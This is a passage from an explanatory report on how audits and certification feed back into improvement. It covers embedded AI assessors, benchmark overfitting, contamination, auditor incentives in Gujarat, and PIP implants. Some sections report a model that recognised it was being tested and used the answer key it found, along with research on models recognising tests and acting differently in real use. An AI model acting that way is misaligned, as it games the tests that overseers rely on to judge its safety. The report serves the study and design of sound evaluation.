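Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. These results are more useful than a count of corrected paperwork because they show that fewer people got hurt. The equivalent for the airline's agent would be a fall in the number of customers whose bookings it revealed to strangers.

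The inspectors, however, worked for a state that can impose penalties. Brad Hammock, a lawyer who represents employers, remarked in *The evidence is in* that enforcement is meant to reduce injuries, and that it would have been bigger news if inspections had made no difference. The study measured the combined effect of the visit, the findings and the threat of punishment, so it cannot show how much the findings would have achieved alone. The state also chose which workplaces to inspect, whereas companies usually volunteer for certification and pay for it. Those companies may be keener to improve, but they may also have fewer faults to fix.

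Scheme owners could test certification directly by immediately auditing half of the companies that had applied for a certificate, auditing the rest a year later, and comparing the harm to customers in the two groups during that year. Those with long waiting lists could do this at little extra cost.

### Terms for assessors inside AI developers

Outside assessors have recently begun working on site at the leading AI developers. They do not grant certificates, and each negotiates its own terms with the company. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what assessors could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

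Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic gives the team's six members equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's reports, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, although Anthropic has said publicly that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

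OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research described its own arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026) collected further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

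| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests | Four months for six people, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
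| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Apollo may use what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

All three assessors can tell the public when redactions affected their conclusions, and METR has already had to do so. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from using it. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

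Redaction does less damage to feedback within the company, because Anthropic knows what it has redacted. Similarly, OpenAI's board committee on safety and security will receive Transluce's complete findings. Limits on the auditor's access are more serious, since an assessor cannot report a fault in something it never saw. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce may publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused, which would at least make the gaps visible.

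Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He also thought that Goodfire's role looked like contract work. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who are to use its findings to improve safety. This may well be the most direct feedback of the four arrangements, but it offers outsiders less assurance. A certification body that worked so closely with a client would also risk breaking the ban on consultancy.

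### A correction to Anthropic's risk report

An earlier review by METR shows how an assessor can give a finding to a developer. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The report's main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed it could. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that one of the 16 had not directly answered the question.

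METR graded this as a significant issue, the middle of three grades, and proposed more accurate wording. It had begun the review on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions. The original version assessed the report as it then stood. The updated version left out the miscounted answer and one minor issue, because METR expected Anthropic to correct both. A certification body would have waited to see the corrected text before closing the findings. METR instead relied on the expected revisions, but promised to publish a further review if the final changes materially affected its opinions (METR, 2026).

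Rewording the report was a correction in the sense of ISO/IEC 17021-1, and a fairly easy one. METR objected more seriously to the survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so 40% and 1% would have been recorded as the same answer. METR recommended finer options, a larger sample and more neutral questions. These would be corrective actions, because they would keep the next survey from having the same weaknesses. METR left its objections in the updated review. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any relevant field.

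METR suggested the wording of a new survey answer, "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". An auditor working under ISO/IEC 17021-1 could not have been so specific. METR had more freedom because it grants no certificates, but if it reviews a later survey that uses its wording, it will be judging its own advice.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of this review or redact parts of it, but did neither. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto, and in October Anthropic gave up the veto for the team on its premises.

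### Conditions for useful feedback

Auditors need access to the product and to the people and records that can explain its faults. Testing the airline's agent would reveal that it accepts a surname as proof of identity, but not that engineers had skipped the risk assessment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to be able to examine the inside of models, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit.

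Findings have to be specific enough to act on and arrive while the organisation can still respond. Outside assessors used to test most AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise when a developer uses a model internally, long before the public does. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each conclusion to include its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. They would keep periodic audits for things that change slowly, such as governance, and add reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of the rest. When a test is meant to stay hidden, specific findings can make it less useful, because a company that learns which scenarios it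 failed can fix those answers and little else.

Even a precise finding is useful only if someone at the organisation has the time, skill and authority to act on it. An airline that buys its AI agent from a supplier may be unable to change the underlying model. It can add safeguards around the agent or pass the finding to the supplier, but the supplier may not be part of the audit. Auditors can help organisations use their limited capacity better by marking the few findings that matter most, a practice the medical trials support.

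Someone also has to return and check whether the organisation acted on the feedback. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) to be repeatable. The exercise covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR gave each company a private report before publishing a joint one. Certification bodies have a stronger position because they return on a fixed schedule and can withdraw the certificate of a company that ignores their findings. Assessors of AI developers can publish criticism within the limits of their agreements, but they need the company's permission to return.

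## How feedback can spoil the test

Detailed feedback helps a company improve, but it also makes it easier to pass the test without improving. Suppose an auditor tells the airline from the invented scheme that its agent failed scenario 612, in which a caller gives another passenger's surname and asks for the seat number. The airline could redesign how its agent checks identity, or it could add one line to the agent's instructions forbidding it to reveal seat numbers. Either change would get the agent through scenario 612 next time and add the same tenth of a percentage point to its score.

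### Three ways to raise a score

If the airline redesigns the identity check, the agent becomes safer even in calls that no scenario describes. The extra line about seat numbers only fits the agent to a known test item, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. A caller who asks for a flight number instead may still get it.

A company can also shift effort from qualities the test doesn't measure to those it does. Suppose the scenarios check whether the agent follows the refund policy, but not whether it helps passengers who don't realise that the airline owes them money. The airline might move engineers from improving that help to improving how well the agent follows the policy. The agent would get better at everything in the test, but passengers could still end up worse off. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Leaderboard Illusion*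 (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives its usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Keeping the scenarios secret makes overfitting harder but does little about Goodhart's law, because a company only needs to know what kind of behaviour the test rewards to shift its effort towards it. The association could find out why a score rose by writing fresh scenarios of the same kind and tracking complaints. If the agent has really improved, it does better on old and fresh scenarios, and complaints fall. If it has been overfitted, it does better only on the old ones. If the airline has shifted its effort, the agent does better on both, but complaints about untested matters rise.

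### How errors grow with repeated testing

Every score reveals some information about a test, even a secret one. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and the airline's agent can handle 88% of the calls that the scenarios represent. The agent has about a 3% chance of reaching 90% by luck. If the airline submits 40 equally good versions that make unrelated mistakes, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three. Real versions of one agent would share many mistakes, which lowers that chance, but repeated attempts still make a pass more likely.

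Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out the general formula. Suppose a company chooses k versions before it sees any scores, and tests each on the same n scenarios, drawn at random from the calls that matter. The chance that any score misses the true rate by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of error:

ε = √( ln(2k/0.05) / 2n )

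The margin grows very slowly with the number of tests, k, roughly as √(log(k)/n), where n is the number of scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios, it is 4.3 percentage points for one test and 6.1 for 40. Doubling the one-test margin would take 64,000 tests.

This formula no longer holds once the company uses each score to design its next version. Blum and Hardt show why with an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them into a final list by majority vote. Each remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final list beats guessing by an amount that grows as √(k/n), although the attacker has learned nothing that would help with new questions.

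For 40 attempts and 1,000 items, √(k/n) is 0.2, but the formula leaves out a constant, so this does not mean a gain of 20 points. A rough calculation for this attack gives a final score of about 54%, which is 4 points above guessing and within the margin for 40 versions chosen in advance. With 400 attempts, the attack gains about 14 points, while the margin for versions chosen in advance rises only to 7 points. A developer can do something similar unintentionally by trying many edits to an agent's instructions and combining those that raised the score.

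### Limiting what each score reveals

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. This hides small gains that come from luck, so participants can't build on them. With k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best announced score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). They also prove that no method can guarantee an error of lower order than √(log(k)/n).

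The Ladder is most useful when there are many attempts. For 1,000 scenarios and 40 attempts, its growth term is about 0.22, no better than the 0.2 for ordinary scoring. At 1,000 attempts, it is only 0.24, while the term for ordinary scoring is 1. These terms leave out constants, and with the constants from the proof, the Ladder could not guarantee an error below 30 points for the association's 40 attempts. But in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth while ordinary scores became badly inflated. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A supplier that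 sells the same agent to ten airlines would in effect have ten accounts.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a different approach, called Thresholdout. The developer has an open set of data, and the tester keeps a hidden set. When the developer asks about a version, the tester compares its results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, the tester returns the open score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ, the tester returns the hidden score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these differences, the tester stops answering.

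Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on pure noise, where no method could truly exceed 50% accuracy. An analyst who used the hidden set both to choose variables and to check the result scored over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported score was within about 4 points of the true one.

In theory, the number of hidden items needs to grow only as log(m)/τ² times roughly √B, where m is the number of questions, τ the permitted error and B the budget. A hidden set can therefore support a very large number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. The guarantee is again useless at the association's scale, because the constants in the proof require over a million scenarios for 40 questions, a 10-point error and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those values for direct use, and they used much looser settings in their experiment.

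A cruder rule gives a better guarantee for 40 attempts. The auditor tells the airline only whether each version passed, and the airline stops once one does. Every answer before a pass is the same, so the airline cannot use the answers to guide its next version, and the margin of 6.1 points holds whatever changes its engineers make. This assumes that the airline learns nothing else about the test. An airline that runs the agent on its own computers could read the test conversations in its logs, so the auditor would have to run the agent somewhere the airline cannot see.

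### Evidence from reused tests

Overfitting has often been milder in practice than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photos on which researchers had tested their models for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

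Overfitting probably doesn't explain the lower scores on the new photos, because the models kept almost the same ranking. Each point gained on the old photos also corresponded to more than a point on the new ones (1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet). If later models had only adapted to the old photos, their advantage should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder.

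Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, checked 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions. Kaggle scores submissions on one part of the hidden data during a competition and decides the winner on another. The two scores agreed well. Even among top submissions, the effect of any overfitting was typically less than one point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or had not split the data at random. Roelofs and colleagues questioned whether limits on reusing test data make results more reliable. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that the two scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably.

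One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats their old best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Another, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that similarity between models reduces the harm from overusing a test set. Deliberate tuning can still do damage. In a Kaggle competition on the Higgs boson, the team that led the public ranking fell to eighth in the final one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

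These results are only partly reassuring for certification. Kaggle competitors win no prize for the score they can see, but a company seeking a certificate is rewarded for that score. Kaggle also limits how often people can resubmit, so we can't tell from its results what would happen without limits. And a stable ranking is little help to a scheme with a pass mark. The top ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72% on the new photos because they were harder, so it would have lost a certificate that required 80%.

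Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, is closer to certification because developers advertise their scores. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues found that the site let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margin of error, so a developer could climb four places by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

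Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of data from the site. When the site's share of the training data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with the favoured developers. Because they could not see the final scores of the private versions, they showed that the rules rewarded repeated testing but not how much Meta gained from it.

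### Leaked answers

A test can also lose its value when its answers end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and the company seeking a certificate may have had no part in it. If the association's scenarios leaked onto the web, the airline's supplier might train its next model on them.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in August 2024, and it became a standard test for new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended dropping the test because it was increasingly contaminated. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then reviewed the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those tasks rejected correct solutions. About 16% of the whole test was therefore faulty,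 and a model that passed the faulty tasks might have seen the expected answers.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. New test items are less likely to have leaked, but nobody has had much time to find their faults.

Secrecy after training may not be enough either. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, distinguish this from contamination because the model obtained the answers during the test.

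### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the models rated the test conversation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best within its family. The researchers asked the models directly, so the results do not show how often a model would consider the question unprompted.

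The effect on behaviour is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, including some that involved controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and the models appeared to suspect a test in only 6% of the robot-control runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such counts are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that effects in earlier experiments varied in size and direction from model to model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found little effect, but also the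 case of an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

A certifier risks passing a model that meets the standard only under test conditions. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs, below the limit of 10%. If it misbehaves 20 percentage points more often in real use, its rate there is 25%. They also prove that an average over both settings cannot reveal the gap. A model that always behaves well in tests and never behaves well in real use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. Auditors therefore have to give the model the same tasks in both settings and report the results separately.

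### What the remedies cost

Every remedy costs somebody money, time or information.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | Main cost | Feedback the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace some scenarios each year | Overfitting and use of leaked answers | Writing and checking new scenarios | Little, but scores from different years are harder to compare |
| Report scores by category, not by scenario | Fixing single items | Almost nothing | Which calls went wrong, and how |
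| Report only pass or fail | Using scores to design the next version | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |
| Limit retests | Passing by luck and gradual tuning | Delay for companies that have made real repairs | Quick confirmation that a repair worked |
| Audit the live agent without warning | Preparing for the day of the test | Auditors' time and the risk of disturbing real bookings | Little, though staff have no time to gather explanations |

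Limiting retests is the easiest way to protect against lucky passes. In the example of an agent with an 88% success rate and a 90% pass mark, cutting the attempts from 40 to three lowers the chance of a lucky pass from about two in three to 8%. Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena let each developer test only a few versions at a time, perhaps three, and publish every score. A scheme could likewise print the number of attempts on the certificate. The main drawback of limiting retests is that a company that fixes a dangerous fault may have to wait for a retest, or may put off its first test until it feels sure of passing.

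Category scores are a reasonable compromise, but they are less precise than an overall score. If the association divides its 1,000 scenarios into ten equal categories, each score rests on 100 scenarios, and its margin of error is about 14 points instead of 4.3. An airline whose refund score drops from 91% to 84% may therefore have no new problem with refunds. Reporting ten scores instead of one also reveals more about the hidden scenarios.

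New scenarios need a trial before they count. The fall in the ImageNet scores shows that even a careful replacement can turn out harder than the original. The association could run 200 new scenarios alongside the old test for a year, compare the difficulty of the two, and adjust the pass mark if necessary. This delays the response to new problems, and every trial run increases the risk of a leak.

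Unannounced audits make it harder for a model to recognise a test if the auditor contacts the agent through the same channel as an ordinary customer, although the wording of a request can still reveal the test. Even then, the audits would show whether the airline was using the agent it had submitted for testing.

Some of these problems come from a conflict over how open a test should be. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, but also want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible. The association could serve both aims by keeping two sets of scenarios. Companies would practise on an open set, with a full explanation of every failure, and the certification body would base its decision on a secret set and report only pass or fail. Scenarios retired from the secret set could join the open one, so the practice material would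 cost little extra. A company that passed the open set and failed the secret one would learn that it had probably overfitted, but not where it had done so.

None of this solves the problem that Goodhart's law describes. Even new, secret and unannounced scenarios reward only the qualities that the association thought to test, so an airline could neglect passengers who don't know they are owed refunds and pass every time.

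## Whether auditors report what they find

A well-designed test is useless if the auditor who runs it leaves the faults out of the report. Auditors have a reason to do so, because the companies they examine usually choose and pay them. The argument that this undermines adaptation has three premises:

1. Companies, scheme owners and regulators rely on audit findings to decide what to change.
2. An auditor earns more by being lenient if the client does the choosing and paying.
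3. Auditors act on that incentive.

If all three hold, audit findings will make companies look better than they are, and people who rely on the findings will change too little.

Feedback depends most on audit findings at the audit level. If the auditor had overlooked the airline's three missing risk assessments, the airline would have had no reason to change how it releases software. A scheme owner can learn from other sources, such as complaints, that certified products are causing harm, but it would not know whether the test or the auditors were at fault. If it wrongly blames the test, it may spend a year rewriting scenarios that auditors never applied properly.

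Leniency attracts clients only if companies can switch auditors and buyers value a lenient auditor's certificate as much as a strict auditor's. Where several schemes compete, a company can also pick the easiest one. An auditor can be lenient without lying, by choosing an easy sample, accepting a weak explanation or grading a major nonconformity as minor.

### Reputation as a restraint

A common argument is that reputation keeps auditors honest, because they sell credibility and a firm known to be lenient would have none to sell. There is some evidence for this from Gujarat, India, where factories hire their own pollution auditors. A reputation for accuracy seems to have allowed auditors there to charge more, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They also expect reputation to work better where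 a few large firms dominate the market.

Credit rating agencies are large and well known, and their record is discouraging. Companies that issue debt usually pay the agency that rates it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which an internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that handled the business side. The difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. A second study compared the ratings that an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

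Reputation also works only if customers eventually discover which audits were wrong. A poor security audit may go unnoticed for years, whereas a default on a debt is public. This worry underlies recent complaints about SOC 2 reports, in which accountants give an opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. In March 2026, an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for these audits, of fabricating evidence and sending its customers to auditors who approved everything. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, called the auditors "certification mills". According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group said that 493 of the 494 reports it examined were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors.

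Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it does not issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for their opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Templates could explain much of the repeated wording, but not the more serious claim that draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions in advance. The trade press has relied largely on the accusers' account, which comes from former customers and a leaked spreadsheet, so the accusations remain unproven.

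Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* recalls that Delve told the magazine in January that it had over 1,000 customers, so if the allegation is true, reputation failed on a large scale. An auditor who gets hundreds of clients through one intermediary also has more to lose by being strict than one who would offend only a single client. The complaints go beyond one company. Kelly (2026), in the *Internal Auditor* column *Boardroom*, warned company boards about "audit mills" that offer cheap and easy assurance. O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has proposed new SOC 2 criteria, but better criteria do not help if auditors fail to apply them. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company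 in October to launch a certification for AI systems and agents.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether auditors respond to incentives comes from Gujarat, whose High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Auditors visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, had to renew their approval from the regulator every two years, and could lose it for inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not stay with one plant for more than three years in a row.

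Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000 to carry out. At such low prices, many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review, so the audits produced almost no feedback.

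Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the incentives for two years, 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit by a private firm, and chose 233 at random for a new system. The other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the report said.
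- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. About 56% of those readings met the legal limits, whereas auditors had reported nearly 85% as compliant. For airborne dust, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, probably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement.

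Anyone who used the auditors' figures to revise the limits would have concluded that nearly every plant complied by a small margin. Subtracting a fixed amount to correct for leniency would not have helped much, because invented readings have little connection to a plant's actual emissions.

The new system cut the gap between reported and actual compliance from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not explain the improvement.

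About six months after the last audits, average pollution readings were also lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system contributed to the result, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14.

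Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up in response to honest reports, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Those plants cleaned up because the regulator was likely to act on the reports. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

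Because the researchers introduced the new system as a package, the trial cannot show how much random assignment, central payment and repeat readings each contributed. Some separate evidence supports the bonus for accuracy. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, though something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, an auditor can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. If plants still choose their auditors, leniency remains a good way to get hired, even with some repeat readings.

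They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but called these figures far from definitive. Two years is also a short time, and the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

The association in the invented scheme could copy most of this. It would collect the audit fees, assign certification bodies at random and repeat the test on eight of the 40 agents each year. Chance would almost never explain a drop from 93% to 86% between two 1,000-scenario tests of the same version of an agent. A management-system audit is harder to repeat, since competent auditors may honestly disagree about how serious a fault is. In fields where clients are complicated, auditors need time to learn how each one works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

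### Training and familiarity

Factors other than money also influence what auditors report. Many multinational companies hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits. Auditors had certified its working conditions weeks earlier. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) cite this case and analyse nearly 17,000 audits that one large firm carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries.

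The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. By comparing different audits of the same supplier, Short and colleagues estimated how the number changed with the payer and the audit team:

| Circumstance | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained team member has taken seven more audit-skills courses | About one more per audit |
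| The team is all female, not all male | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, not all male | 7% more |

The result on payment agrees with the Gujarat trial but is weaker evidence, because payment was not randomly assigned. The estimate of the familiarity effect controls for the number of earlier audits, so it does not simply reflect suppliers fixing their faults over time. Returning auditors may sympathise with managers they know, or keep looking where they found problems last time. General education mattered less than specific training, since auditors with postgraduate degrees did not record significantly more violations.

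These figures count what auditors wrote down, and nobody checked them against actual conditions. A well-trained team might find more real dangers or might record more trivial ones. By its fourth audit, a supplier had nearly three fewer recorded violations than at its first, but it could have improved conditions or learned what auditors look for. Another paper by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) strengthens the case for training. Suppliers improved working conditions more when their auditors were highly trained, especially if the buyer's monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach.

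Changing auditors regularly should make reports somewhat more complete, but it may make the feedback less effective. In the medical trials, feedback was linked to larger gains when it involved a respected colleague who already knew the recipient. Keeping one familiar auditor on an otherwise new team might preserve some of that benefit, but the reports may still be less complete, because Short and colleagues found the 4% drop in teams with even one returning member.

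### Fraud and the PIP breast implants

An honest, well-trained auditor can still miss a fraud if the audit procedure never leads to the evidence. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants with certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. The approved design specified medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants.

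TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or tested an implant. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law had not imposed a general duty to do these things, although a notified body had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts have reached conflicting decisions on whether TÜV Rheinland was negligent.

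TÜV Rheinland's auditors looked only at the documents PIP prepared for them, so they would have missed the industrial silicone even if a central fund had paid TÜV Rheinland. Comparing purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants sold might have exposed it, as might testing implants bought from a clinic. EU rules adopted in 2017 require notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

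Auditors of AI developers depend heavily on what the company shows them, especially at the lower of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, so for now an AI certificate cannot exclude a fraud like PIP's.

### The American audit oversight board

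Another remedy is to inspect the auditors. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act placed auditors of American public companies under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had supported requiring companies to change auditors, but this did not become law.

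The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 companies, and normally at least once every three years if they audit fewer, according to its *Inspection Procedures*. Inspectors check whether a selection of a firm's audits met PCAOB standards. They also examine the firm's quality control, including staff training and supervision. They do not try to find every fault, and the PCAOB warns readers not to treat an inspection report as an overall rating.

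Criticisms of quality control stay private at first. PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the firm has 12 months to show that it has dealt with them, after which the board publishes any that it considers unresolved. Suppose inspectors find that a firm lets junior staff approve difficult estimates without review. The public learns of the problem only if the firm does too little to fix it within the year. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* stresses that publication reflects how much effort and progress the firm made on those criticisms.

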